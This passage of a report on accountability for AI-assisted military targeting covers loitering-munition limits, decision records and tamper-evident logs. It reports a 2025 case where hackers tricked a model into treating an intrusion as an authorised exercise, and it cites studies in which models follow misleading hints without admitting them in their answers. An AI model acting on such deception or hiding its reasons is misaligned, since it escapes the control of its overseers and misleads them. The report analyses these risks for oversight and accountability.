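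| Stopping conditions | A recall order; a possible position error above 300 metres; a fault; the radar falling silent | Software, and an officer who watches drone video of the box and can send the recall |
| Radio link failure | The munition may attack for up to 15 minutes after the last contact. It must then disarm, fly to an empty disposal area and crash there. | A timer on the munition |

The rule for a failed link had to balance two risks. If the munition had to stop attacking as soon as it lost contact, the enemy could protect the radar by jamming the link. If it could continue for the full two hours, it might attack long after the officer had seen a crowd gather and tried to recall it. The colonel set the limit at fifteen minutes, judging that the last look at the box would stay reliable for about that long. The limit could be longer in an empty desert and might have to be zero near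 a busy road.

### A limit that software can enforce, and one that it can't

The area limit is fairly easy to turn into code. The munition estimates where the radar is, and the software blocks attacks on anything outside the box. If the estimate could be wrong by 300 metres, the software should also block attacks on targets within 300 metres of the edge. This shrinks the usable box to 9.4 km by 9.4 km, or about 88 of the original 100 square kilometres before subtracting the no-strike sites. Engineers can test the rule thousands of times in simulation, and an investigator can later compare the point of impact with the map. The rule still depends on the munition calculating its own position correctly. An enemy's false satellite navigation signals might lead it outside the box while its calculated position is still inside, so the munition needs a second way to navigate and must stop the attack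 when the two disagree.

Proportionality is much harder. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Suppose that at 07:20 the radar's crew parks its truck beside a bus full of people fleeing the fighting. The munition detects radio signals, not people, and the bus is not on any list. Engineers could add a camera and a program that counts people, which might well prevent some terrible attacks. But the count would help estimate only the harm, and the military advantage can change too. If headquarters cancelled the air raid at 07:00, destroying the radar may now be worth much less, and the munition cannot take this into account unless somebody sends it an update.

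The 500-metre rule around no-strike sites makes part of the judgement checkable by a machine. It is useful but crude, since it would stop an attack 450 metres from an empty school and allow one next to the bus. The colonel could also plan for the worst case and sign only if an attack would be acceptable anywhere in the box where a radar might plausibly be, at any time before 08:00. This would rule out nearly every launch in a city, perhaps correctly, but it could work at sea or in a desert.

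A related duty is to cancel an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or that the harm would be excessive. The pilot of a crewed aircraft can notice this, but with the munition only the officer watching the video can, and only while the link works. After the link fails, the written limits alone must prevent such an attack for as long as the munition may still strike.

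### Reviews, tests and updates

The colonel can judge the radar, the area and the hour, but relies on earlier work by testers and lawyers to know whether the signal library confuses an air-defence radar with a weather radar. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether the law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare, and some states outside the treaty carry out similar reviews. Khachatryan argues in *Military AI Challenges Human Accountability* that legal, technical and operational authorities should sign each review, and that militaries should test every AI tool against deliberate attempts to make it fail.

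A review can also set limits on the order. If testers tried the munition only over land, the reviewers could approve it only for use over land, because ships carry many civilian radars. The colonel's order could then set tighter limits than the review, but not looser ones. Decision-support software could more easily miss review, even if it picks out houses to bomb, because it does not itself apply force and a military may not classify it as a weapon.

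Tests cannot prove that the munition will never mistake a civilian radar for a target. Suppose testers expose it to civilian radars 300 times and it makes no such mistake. If its true error rate were 1 percent, the chance of that result would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent. The tests therefore make an error rate above 1 percent unlikely, but a lower rate remains possible. At 1 percent, a munition that encounters five civilian radars would have almost a 5 percent chance of mistaking at least one for a target. A smaller box or a shorter flight reduces the number of such encounters, which is another reason to set these limits tightly.

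The calculation also holds only if the tests resemble the battlefield. Human Rights Watch argues that simulations and formal methods can assess AI systems only partially, and that the systems' opacity makes evaluation even less reliable. This objection is strongest for models that interpret video or text, because their inputs vary so widely. A program that compares radar signals with a fixed library is much easier to test, though an enemy could still imitate a civilian signal or place a decoy.

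The 300 tests apply only to the version the testers used, so the order names that version. The launch equipment should compute a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the files on the munition and arm the munition only if the hash matches the approved one. If engineers added a third radar type to the library the night before the launch, the colonel's signature would still be on the order, but the munition would now attack something that neither the colonel nor the lawyers had considered. An update should therefore suspend the earlier approval until a named officer has compared the versions and decided which tests and legal checks to repeat. A new colour on the operator's display may require almost no repeat tests or checks, but a change to the library, the map or the rule for a failed link should require a new signature.

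Reviewing updates takes time, and the delay can be dangerous. If the enemy changes its radar signals, the old library may miss them, and aircrews could die while lawyers review the new one. Militaries could reduce the delay by preparing tests in advance and approving some kinds of update as a class, within stated bounds. Khachatryan favours repeating the legal review as the software changes, which is more realistic than a single review before purchase, but the proposal doesn't specify how large a change must be to require a new review. If nobody writes down that threshold, engineers under pressure will decide it case by case.

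A version change can be harder to notice in decision-support software. A supplier that hosts a model can replace it overnight, and a commander may then receive different recommendations through an unchanged interface. The military therefore needs a contract that prevents changes without its consent, and should treat a new model as it would a new signal library.

### AI agents that act

So far, software has either advised a person or attacked within a fixed set of rules. An AI agent, a model that can use other software to carry out a task, doesn't fit either description. If an officer asked one to prepare a strike on a radar, the agent might redirect a surveillance drone, query a database, choose a munition, fill in the mission file and send it to the launch crew. The officer may have authority for the strike without having made most of these choices.

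Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, describes this as a gap between the authority a commander holds and the authority a system exercises in the seconds before anyone can intervene. Oktenli gives three reasons for the gap: agents can finish an action before a human reviewer reacts, a series of harmless-looking steps can add up to serious harm, and an enemy can manipulate a model into ignoring its limits. In an attack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025, hackers tricked a model into treating the operation as an authorised defensive exercise. The model then did most of the work of breaking into roughly thirty organisations, with people making decisions at only a handful of points.

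Oktenli proposes putting the permission check outside the model, ideally tied to hardware that the model does not control. Before a high-stakes action, the system would pause for a fixed time and abort if no authorisation came. Low-risk, reversible actions, such as collecting more sensor data, could go ahead automatically, while a strike that risks irreversible harm would need a person's explicit approval. This is better than instructing the model to stay within its authority, because deceiving the model does not by itself defeat the check. It also suits software from outside suppliers, since the check works even if nobody in the unit understands the model.

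The proposal handles slow review and persuasion better than it handles a series of individually harmless steps. If the agent has chosen which images to collect and which reports to include in the file, the officer may explicitly approve a strike based on badly incomplete information. A check on the final step would still allow the strike because the approval is valid. The limits on an agent should therefore also cover preparation, for example by forbidding it to edit the no-strike list or leave contrary reports out of a target file. Aborting by default is also risky, because an aircraft may be shot down if the agent fails to attack a radar in time. Oktenli presents a design but no trial results, so it is unclear how often soldiers would find the pauses intolerable and switch them off.

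### Naming one commander

All these checks bring back the problem of many hands. If the munition hits the bus, the governments that approved the target set, the general who wrote the annex, the engineers, testers and lawyers behind the software, the colonel and the launch crew can each blame somebody else. More procedure could make this worse, since every new signature adds another person who was only partly responsible.

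This can happen even with ordinary weapons and detailed doctrine. POGO's *Questions Congress Should Ask About Caribbean Boat Strikes*, an analysis by an American watchdog group, covers boat strikes that began in September 2025. Its suggested questions for the Pentagon include who was serving as joint force commander, who judged the boats to be lawful targets, and whether anyone had compressed or circumvented the targeting cycle. The group argues that the commander who validates a target, advised by military lawyers, is ultimately responsible for its legality, but this helps Congress only if it can find out who that commander was.

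The usual answer is to name one commander for each attack or class of attacks, which some proposed bills would require. For the munition, that commander is the colonel, who must answer for the decision to launch with that version, in that box, at that hour, even if the lawyer agreed or the software chose the target. Being named beforehand also gives the colonel a reason to ask difficult questions while the order can still be changed. An investigator would then start with one name and a signed set of limits, which would be part of the decision record.

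The reply is weakest when a commander authorizes a class of attacks. A colonel who approves one munition for one bounded area can study the map, but one who signs a standing order for every radar in a province, with fifty launches a day, is answerable for attacks that no commander considered individually. Short expiry times and a cap on the number of launches would help, but they would reduce the speed that made the weapon attractive.

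A named commander may also have too little power over what went wrong. If the engineers knew that the library confused two radars and left this out of the test report, the colonel could have done everything properly and still have launched a munition that attacked a civilian radar. Punishing the colonel would be unfair, and a court that sees this may punish nobody. The people responsible for the library, the tests and the legal review therefore have to be named as well as the colonel, so that a forum can judge each person's contribution, as Bovens prefers.

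Even this may not be enough in a coalition. The intelligence, the munition and the colonel may each come from a different country, with its own courts and secrets. The colonel's superiors could order an investigation and still be unable to question the foreign analyst who added the radar to the target library.

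## What must a decision record contain?

A decision record should contain what investigators will need to find out. For the house that the commander took for a command post, they would ask what information the force held, what the system recommended and what the alternatives were. They would also ask who decided, what that person saw, how long they took and which limits applied. If the software kept what a foreign analyst entered, an investigator who cannot question the analyst may still be able to read it.

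### From questions to fields

A decision record should show what the commander saw, which is harder to establish than the commander's name, the time or the order number. According to CSET, decision-support software lets users build their own dashboards, so two officers can open the same target and see different information. The software should therefore save the screen as it appeared, or enough settings to rebuild it.

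Investigators also need to know where each item came from. *Decision Provenance* (2018) proposes tracking data as it moves between connected systems, including who supplied it and how each system processed it. For the house, investigators might find that a phone match and an intelligence report that looked like separate sources both came from one phone.

A decision record should show how unusual the input was, because a confidence score means little if the model was trained on few similar inputs. *TRACE* (2026), a proposed record format for AI agents, illustrates this with an invented flood rescue. A model forecasts success at 0.92 for one route, but the input scores 0.82 on a measure of unfamiliarity, so the system blocks the plan until a drone has checked the route. Similarly, a targeting model trained mainly on city buildings might report equally high confidence about a farmhouse.

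A decision record must contain the alternatives, because without them nobody can say whether a choice was reasonable. *Brain API* (2026), a paper on control software for AI agents, tested two kinds of record against six questions an auditor might ask. The software's own decision record contained all six answers, while a plain log of approvals and rejections contained two. The perfect score is unsurprising because the paper set its own questions, but a log that stores only one proposal and one verdict can't show what else was possible. In a strike, the alternatives include waiting. Khachatryan bases a similar requirement on the law, arguing that proportionality requires a clear record of the options considered and of how military advantage was weighed against civilian harm.

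*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) lists ten questions that any decision record should answer. Two are easy to overlook: what the decision does not establish, and what must stay true for it to hold. An entry for the house might state that the label "command post" does not establish who else lives there, and that it lapses if the phone moves. Otherwise people may copy the label to other lists, where readers will take it as settled fact.

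A force cannot store everything, and *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) warns that people may disagree about which details are relevant and that the answer may change over time. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) offers a compromise, which is to keep brief data on every event and full evidence for high-stakes decisions. A force should keep full evidence for any nomination that could lead to a strike. It should do the same for rejected nominations, so that a reviewer can check whether anyone ever rejects one.

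### What published proposals would store

A *Space Review* article sets a minimum of three records: the state the system observed and its confidence, the available options with their scores, and the model version. The first lets a reviewer tell a poor decision from one based on poor information. The version matters because some military AI models are likely to change within hours, according to *Software-Defined Defence* (Sofia, Mendez and colleagues, 2026). The article mainly concerns software that allocates resources such as satellite bandwidth in milliseconds, which may be why its minimum leaves out what a person saw and how long they took. It separately recommends that contracts require a record of the authority claimed.

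In *The case for an ethical black box* (2017), the robotics researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, continuously storing sensor data and the robot's internal status. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) predicted that a log of a robot's ethical reasoning would let an investigator discover "exactly why" it had decided wrongly. This is plausible for a robot that follows explicit rules, but the internal state of a neural network is a very long list of numbers. An investigator could have all of them and still not know why the network mistook a house for a command post.

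*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) presents a later draft standard whose fields include motor commands, battery level, camera images and a code for the robot's decision with its reason. The recorder must also hold the name of a responsible person. But apart from bookkeeping such as the time, every field in the operating records is optional, so a robot could comply without storing anything about why it acted. When the memory is full, the recorder overwrites the oldest entries. Losing them rarely matters when investigating a collision, but a wrong strike may have been caused by a database entry made years earlier.

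*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) works through an invented case in which an elderly woman falls at home and her care robot fails to call for help. The log shows that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's sensors, but has no entry for the fall. Investigators learn from a cleaner that the robot was regularly wiped with disinfectant, which had almost certainly damaged the robot's own sensors. They need both the log and the interviews. The research group has since staged mock accidents with volunteers to practise combining the two, including one described in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024).

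The comparison with aviation is limited because air accident investigators use what they collect to improve safety and keep it separate from questions of blame, so that staff will speak openly. A decision record meant for accountability lacks this protection, and people may write it to defend themselves. Brandes cites a survey of 100 practitioners, some of whom described colleagues changing the timing or content of records, or falsifying them.

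In Joshua Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021), traceability covers how developers created a system and for what purpose, as well as how it worked. A strike record can include this earlier history by pointing to the test report and the legal review. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* would add any risks that officials waived. An investigator could then discover, for example, that testers had tried the munition's signal library only over land.

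These proposals complement each other, but combining them takes work. Solozobov examined more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and found none that linked a model's output to the rules applied, the exchanges between systems and the human oversight. One format, from a battle management system, could trace data from one algorithm to the next, but only if all of them used the same message system.

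### A record for the loitering munition

If the munition from the previous section attacked at 07:21, just after the bus stopped beside the radar, the force might have the following record.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Authority | Order signed by the named colonel at 05:20, under the air commander's delegation; legal advice attached |
| Known at signing | Radar last detected at 04:50; no civilians in the 05:10 drone video; estimated civilian harm low |
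| Alternatives | Attack by crewed aircraft, rejected as too dangerous; waiting, rejected because of the 07:30 air raid |
| Limits | As in the order, including 15 minutes after loss of contact. Reason given: "little traffic on this road before 08:00" |
| Software | Hash matched the approved version at 06:30; launch at 06:35 |
| Signals examined | 06:52: weather radar, match score 0.31, no attack. After 07:09:40: no data |
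| Last contact | 07:09:40, inside the box, possible position error 40 metres |
| Human intervention | 07:20:30: officer sees the bus on drone video and sends a recall; no acknowledgement |
| Result | 07:21:15: explosion beside the radar truck, inside the box, on drone video |

A reviewer can infer from this record that the colonel had the authority, the launch crew loaded the approved software, and the attack came 11 minutes and 35 seconds after the last contact, within the fifteen-minute limit. The officer tried to stop the attack 45 seconds before the explosion. The reviewer can also test the colonel's reason for the limit, which was a guess if nobody had ever counted the traffic on that road.

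But the reviewer can't tell which signal the munition matched, because that entry was stored only on board and the explosion destroyed it. It was probably the radar's, given where the munition hit. The missing acknowledgement suggests a jammed link, but the record would look the same if the munition had received the recall and a software fault had kept it from turning away. Radio logs from other units might show which happened. The munition could be built to send the matched signal in a short message just before its dive, though jamming might block that too. The record is marked "no data" after 07:09:40. If the entries just stopped there, a reader might conclude that the munition had found no other signals.

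### A record for the house

The record for a target nominated by decision-support software can be much fuller, since the equipment survives.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Information held | 14 video clips, three matches of one phone to the address, and a two-day-old report of children there |
| Analyst's own view, entered before the score appeared | 14:02: "Possible command post. Don't know who lives there." |
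| Recommendation | Command post 0.87, home 0.09, other 0.04; model version and unfamiliarity measure attached |
| Options offered | Strike now, ranked first; watch for six more hours, ranked second |
| Model's written summary | "Repeated visits by armed men indicate a command post." |
| Shown to the commander | Map marker, label, score, summary and one video still. The analyst's note and the report of children were under a "sources" tab. |
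| Commander's actions | Opened the nomination at 14:06:10, enlarged the still, did not open the tab, approved at 14:07:30 |
| Authority and limits | Delegation for urgent targets with low estimated civilian harm; no-strike list checked at 14:05 |
| Commander's reason | "Valid military target." |

The reviewer can see that the force held a report of children and that the commander approved the strike after eighty seconds without opening the tab that contained it. The designers of the display also bear some responsibility, because they put the most important reason for doubt behind a tab. The reviewer can't see whether the commander had heard about the children by radio or had watched the house all morning on another screen. The score is only the model's output and is not itself evidence that the house was a command post. A score of 0.87 means "right 87 percent of the time" only if somebody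 has compared such scores with what turned out to be true.

### Running the decision again

Replay means running the same model version on the stored inputs. If the model scores the house 0.87 again, this supports the record's account of the recommendation. If not, either the record is incomplete or something else has changed. Investigators can also change one input at a time to see what the score depended on. A successful replay doesn't show that the inputs were true, and it can't reproduce the commander's part in the decision. Brandes therefore wants each record to state whether anyone can repeat the decision and which parts, such as a person's judgment, no one can repeat.

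Replaying a decision may give a different result because a language model usually picks each word partly by chance. Operators can switch this randomness off or store the seed, the number that starts the random sequence. Small differences may still remain because computers round their results and may add numbers in a different order each time. With rounding to three digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total then rounds to 101. Such a difference is usually harmless, but it can push a score from 0.799 to 0.801 when the threshold for nomination is 0.800. One failed replay is therefore weak evidence of tampering. Running the model a hundred times is a better test. If it nominates the house in 97 runs, the original result was typical, but if it does so in only 12, the force acted on an unusual result.

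If the supplier deletes the old model after an update, replay can become impossible, so the contract should require the supplier to keep it. Much software also looks things up while it runs, so the record has to include what the software retrieved at the time. Otherwise, a replay six months later would query a database that somebody may have corrected after the strike. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of AI agents log inputs, uses of other software, outputs and rejected plans, which would cover most of this.

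Missing sensor data is the hardest problem to repair. If the force kept only compressed copies of the 14 clips, the model may score them differently from the originals. Even if the munition's signal-matching program is repeatable, no one can rerun the match, because the signal that triggered the attack is gone.

### The reasons a language model gives

The model's summary attributes the nomination to visits by armed men. Even if the visits happened, they may not be the reason for the nomination. A language model produces each word through a huge number of numerical operations. It generates an explanation the same way, without a list of causes to draw on, so the explanation can be convincing without describing the computation behind the decision. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that asking for an explanation may change the decision, and that models may give misleading reasons out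 of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear.

In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) tested 12 open-weight models, which outsiders can download and run, on 498 multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer key. Each model wrote out its reasoning before giving a visible answer, and Young searched both texts for words connected with the hint. In the 10,506 cases where a model chose the wrong answer that the hint suggested, both texts mentioned the hint 32.4 percent of the time, only the reasoning mentioned it 55.4 percent of the time, and neither did 11.8 percent of the time.

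Keywords are a crude measure because a model can refer to a professor in other words, and the count may include cases in which the model would have made the same mistake without the hint. A companion study, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), covered 41,832 runs and used a panel of AI judges as well as text matching. The reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the answer in 39.7 to 89.9 percent of cases, depending on the model. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale had the highest rate, and in the keyword study it mentioned the hint only in its reasoning in 92.5 percent of cases. A force that stored only the visible answers would therefore lose most of the evidence.

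Exam questions differ too much from targeting for these rates to carry over, but the mechanism might. The file on the house could contain a note that a general already considers it a command post, and a model that followed the note could still give armed men as its reason.

Recording a model's full reasoning helps but doesn't guarantee an explanation of its decision. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) identified 71 pairs of responses in which the same model gave opposite answers to the same question under two test conditions. The reasoning within these pairs was 96 percent as similar as the reasoning within pairs whose answers agreed. An investigator who read only the reasoning steps would often have had trouble guessing the answer.

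A better approach is to test the stated reason. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it mentions a factor when, and only when, adding that factor changes the decision. Investigators can apply this test to the house by replaying the decision with parts of the file removed. If the score stays at 0.86 without the clips of armed men but falls to 0.35 without the phone matches, the nomination depended on the phone and the summary was misleading. Investigators should also remove both together, because if either is enough for a nomination, removing only one won't change the decision. One weakness of the test is that a file with parts removed may be unlike anything in the model's training data.

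### A button press and a judgment

The entry "approved at 14:07:30" proves at most that someone using the commander's account pressed a button. Adding a box for reasons doesn't solve this, because people soon learn to fill it with a stock phrase. Brandes examined 25 statements that online platforms had filed under EU law to explain why they restricted some content. In 18 of them, the platform gave no free-text explanation of why the content fell under the rule, just as "Valid military target" doesn't explain why a target is valid. The exact count is uncertain because a language model coded the statements, though Brandes checked the coding.

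Software doesn't help much in catching this. Brandes also turned three invented records into 164 versions with one defect each. A standard format check rejected all 51 that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113, which had faults such as empty fields or references to evidence that wasn't listed. Stricter checks can find empty fields, but only a reader can tell whether the text is about this house or would fit any house, and even a specific answer may be false.

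The analyst's entry at 14:02 is more useful because the analyst wrote it before seeing the score. It records the analyst's initial judgment, so a reviewer can check whether the score changed it. When people see the score first, a reviewer can't tell whether they agree with the software or are just repeating it. However, the nomination itself reveals what the software concluded, so to get an independent view, the force would have to mix in some buildings that the software had not nominated.

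Medicine offers some evidence for this measure. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who had to record a provisional finding before seeing the AI's advice were less likely to agree with it, whether it was right or wrong, and the extra step did not slow them down. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's second opinion. The measure seems to produce more independent opinions, which is what a reviewer needs, but the study doesn't show that it produces better ones. The study was also small and did not test decisions like whether to approve a strike within ninety seconds.

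Rejections and changes are better evidence of judgment than approvals, because the person had to depart from the software's suggestion. Solozobov includes a field group for human overrides, and *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) links it to the "independence of human judgment". An empty override field is ambiguous, though, since the software may have been right. A force could reduce the ambiguity in exercises by slipping in nominations it knows are wrong. If a commander approves those as quickly as the others, a reviewer has good reason to doubt that the commander checks nominations carefully in real operations.

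## How can an outsider trust a record made by the military itself?

The force that struck the house also wrote the record of the strike, stores it, and decides who may read it. An outsider can rely on that record only if it is unaltered, belongs to a complete set, was true when written, and is open to the outsider. A record can have any of these properties without the others. Cryptography, the mathematics of protecting information, is very good at exposing alterations and helps find missing records, but it does little about false entries or secrecy.

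Britain's Independent Inquiry relating to Afghanistan has faced all of these problems. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Independent inquiry into alleged unlawful activity by British armed forces* (2025), it is examining special forces operations between mid-2010 and mid-2013 and whether earlier investigations were adequate. The inquiry has not yet published findings, so the allegations remain unproven. Although the case is not about AI, reviewers of AI-assisted strikes could easily have the same trouble with records.

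### Hashes, chains and signatures

A hash, the fingerprint that the launch equipment checks before arming the munition, has a fixed length, often 32 bytes, however long the file is. A cryptographic hash function is one for which nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992, *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*). Suppose an officer changes the approval time in the record of the house from 14:07:30 to 14:09:30, so that the commander seems to have taken 200 seconds instead of 80. The record's hash changes completely, and anyone who kept the old hash can tell that the record was altered. But if the force has the only copy of the old hash, the officer can replace that too.

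A hash chain links the entries of a log. The software computes each hash from the new entry together with the previous hash:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, entry *n*)

Changing entry 4 changes every later hash. But a computer could rebuild the rest of the chain in seconds, so the chain protects entries only up to the latest hash that somebody else holds.

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, used secret keys to protect logs on a machine that an attacker might capture. An earlier version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, gives the steps. The machine and a trusted computer elsewhere start with the same secret key. The machine uses this key to compute the first entry's authentication code, which nobody could produce without the key. It then hashes the key, keeps the result as the key for the next entry,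 and destroys the old key. Hash functions work in only one direction, so an attacker who seizes the machine after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 but cannot recover the earlier keys. The attacker cannot forge the first 500 entries, and cannot read them either, because the machine encrypted each one with a key derived from the key it has since destroyed.

An enemy who captures the machine can still delete entries, but the trusted computer will detect the deletions when the machine next makes contact. Entries written after the capture have no protection, because the enemy controls what the machine writes.

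This design protects a force from its enemy, but outsiders still have to trust the force, which holds the starting key and can recompute every code. Yavuz, Ning and Reiter (2011) point out that the public cannot verify logs that rely on shared secret keys. An outsider needs digital signatures, which take more computation. A private key creates each signature, and a matching public key can only check it. If the commander's identity card holds a private key, a signature shows that somebody used that card to approve the strike. It doesn't show when, so a commander under pressure could sign a more flattering version a week later.

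### Proving that one record belongs

Suppose a force makes 17,000 records during a campaign and a court asks for one of them. With a chain, the court might need thousands of hashes to connect that record to the latest one. A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter.

transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* gives an example with four records. The software hashes each record, hashes the results in two pairs, and then hashes those two results together to produce the tree head, which depends on all four records. To check record 1, a reviewer hashes it, combines the result with the hash of record 2, combines that with the hash of the other pair, and compares the outcome with the tree head. The reviewer needs only two hashes from the force and never sees the other records.

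Proving that one of 17,000 records belongs to the tree takes at most 15 hashes. Each doubling of the number of records adds one hash to the proof, and 17,000 falls between 16,384 (14 doublings) and 32,768 (15 doublings). At 32 bytes each, the hashes take up at most 480 bytes. The proof must also state whether each hash goes on the left or the right, which adds at most 15 bits.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, tested a tree of this kind on a log of 80 million events. A proof took 3 kilobytes, where a classic hash chain might have needed 800 megabytes. Their design also lets a reviewer check that a growing log still contains its old entries. Suppose a reviewer has the tree head from Monday, when the log held three records, and the one from Friday, when it held seven. The force sends five hashes, which cover records 1 and 2 together, record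 3, record 4, records 5 and 6 together, and record 7. The reviewer computes Monday's tree head from the first two hashes and Friday's from all five. If both results match the tree heads the reviewer already has, nobody has changed or removed the first three records since Monday.

### One hash a day

A force can make any later change to its records detectable, even one it makes itself, by depositing one hash a day with an outside body. At midnight, its software computes a single hash covering all records so far, called the tree head, and sends it to, for example, the clerk of a parliament. The clerk receives 32 bytes that reveal nothing about any strike. If an officer edits a strike's approval time three months later, the records will no longer match the deposited hash.

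Bayer and colleagues suggested printing such values in newspaper advertisements, since libraries in many places preserve newspapers. The company Surety does this in the New York Times. According to Surety's *Advantages of Using AbsoluteProof*, anyone can check a file against the printed value without relying on the company.

Both the hashes and the deposits can reveal secret information. A proof for one record can include the hash of its neighbour, and if the neighbour is short and predictable, a reviewer could work out its text by hashing likely texts until one matched. Adding a long random number to each record before hashing prevents this. The force should also make a deposit on days when nothing happens, so that the deposits don't reveal when it is busy.

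A deposit only proves what the record contained at that moment. The commander approved the strike on the house at 14:07:30, so a midnight deposit leaves nearly ten hours to rewrite the record. Hourly deposits would shorten that window. A dishonest force could also give different values to two outside bodies and show each a different history. This is a serious problem for public logs such as Certificate Transparency, which covers the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues (2020) found few methods for users to confirm that they all see the same log, and none suited to near-term use. The problem is much smaller with two or three depositories, because their staff can compare values.

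An investigation may also come decades after a strike, when computers might be able to break today's signatures or hash functions. Bayer and colleagues propose using a newer method to time-stamp the record and its old certificate together, before the old method fails.

### Finding missing records

A tree can prove that it contains a record, but it can't show that someone failed to enter one. Serial numbers help expose such gaps. The software can number each nomination when it first appears, before anyone knows whether it will lead to a strike, and put the record in the matching place in the tree. If a reviewer finds 8,114 and 8,116 but not 8,115, someone has to explain the missing record. The left and right turns in a proof give the record's position, and each number has only one position, so the force also can't store two versions of a decision and later produce the more convenient one.

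*Building a Cryptographic Flight Recorder for Military AI*, a 2026 proposal from the VeritasChain Standards Organization, adds a rule that every strike recommendation must have exactly one human response, such as approval, rejection or referral to a higher command. A program could check this rule. The proposal consists of a specification and sample code, so it doesn't show that such a log would work in a war.

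Neither check catches a strike that never went through the software. To find one, a reviewer can compare the strike records with munitions counts from the depots. Suppose a depot issues 240 missiles in a month and gets 31 back, while the strike records account for 203, leaving six unexplained. Those six may have been faulty or lost in a crash, but somebody may also have left a strike out of the records. Depot staff count missiles for supply and safety, so anyone hiding a strike would have to falsify the depot's counts too.

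Comparing military counts can expose large gaps in the public record. Military Times' *The U.S. military's stats on deadly airstrikes are wrong* (2017) reported that a public US Air Force database listed 615 airstrikes in Afghanistan for 2016, while American forces there counted 1,071. Army helicopters and drones had carried out the missing 456. For Iraq and Syria, the Pentagon's website listed 17,861 coalition strikes through January 2017, but the Air Force had already counted 23,740 by the end of 2016.

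An official denied that the military was hiding strikes, and the gap in the record may partly reflect differing definitions of "airstrike". A senior Army official said an Apache helicopter supporting ground troops was not, in the official's view, conducting one. A rule that requires a record for every airstrike could therefore leave the same gap even if everyone reported honestly. The rule should require a record for every weapon release.

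These checks can show that records are missing but can't restore them, so someone outside the unit also needs copies. In 2016, British military police wanted to copy a special forces server for a murder investigation. The BBC reports that special forces headquarters promised in writing that nobody would modify or delete data while moving it to a new system. A contractor then ran a program that permanently erased files already marked as deleted. The contractor said this was done to speed up the move. The lead investigator wrote in a log that it was "impossible to determine what has been deleted", according to Forces News' *Royal Military Police told to 'take no action' over special forces data*.

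Special forces had backups but never gave them to the police. The public inquiry didn't learn where the backups were until December 2023, when hearings about the deletion prompted someone to come forward. The Independent reports that the inquiry has since recovered data from them. If an outside body had held a hash of every file, investigators could have worked out which files were missing, but they would still have needed the backups to read those files.

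Even an institution that wants to cooperate may not know what records it holds. In September 2026, three and a half years into the SAS war crimes inquiry, the Ministry of Defence disclosed another 97 million files. Barker (2026) reports in *SAS war crimes inquiry faces another setback* that only about 1,200 might be relevant. The inquiry's chair, Lord Justice Haddon-Cave, said the "somewhat casual way" the ministry had announced them "did not give cause for confidence". The ministry admitted a "regrettable failure", according to an article for the charity Action on Armed Violence (Overton, 2026, *MoD admits ‘regrettable failure’ after 97 million files found*).

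### Records that were false from the start

Lawyers in the British case allege that SAS units submitted false combat reports and planted weapons on civilians, according to Arab News' *SAS commanders ordered to preserve information for Royal Military Police*. If so, a tamper-evident log would have preserved the false reports as submitted. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious user of their system could insert garbage.

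Software can also record something false without anyone lying. In the VeritasChain sample code, strike approvals include by default a statement that the commander reviewed the estimate of civilian harm. Unless somebody changed that default, the software would sign and seal the statement even if the commander had never opened the estimate. The code also marks every recommended strike as complying with the rules of engagement. A real system would presumably be more careful, but a reviewer should ask which entries describe something the software detected and which are defaults.

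An outsider can best test a military record by comparing it with evidence from another source. Overton (2026), in *Most SAS soldiers refused to answer questions over alleged unlawful killings*, reports that investigators have found 10,000 photographs from the disputed raids, which they can compare with the written reports. Such comparisons are more useful when a unit deposits its report early, because it must commit to an account before it knows what other evidence will appear. If a unit deposits its report in the evening and a resident posts a video the next morning, the unit can't quietly change the report to fit the video.

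### How many records to check

Reading every record is rarely practical. If a careful review of one record takes two hours, 17,000 records would take one person about seventeen years of full-time work. A random sample of 300 would take about fifteen weeks.

Suppose that 1 percent of the records are defective, for example because the person who approved the strike had no authority to do so. The reviewer then has about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one defective record in a sample of 300, by the same calculation as for the 300 radar tests of the munition. If only 0.1 percent are defective, the chance falls to about 26 percent, and the reviewer would need to draw nearly 3,000 records to bring it back to 95 percent.

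These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every defect. A reviewer who overlooks half of them has only a 78 percent chance of finding one when 1 percent of the records are defective. Overlooked defects are a real concern with approvals that look proper but involved no thought.

The reviewer should choose the sample after the force has deposited the hash of its records. If staff know beforehand which records the reviewer will read, they can tidy those and neglect the rest. A public lottery draw held after the deposit could supply random numbers for selecting the sample, so that neither side can influence the choice.

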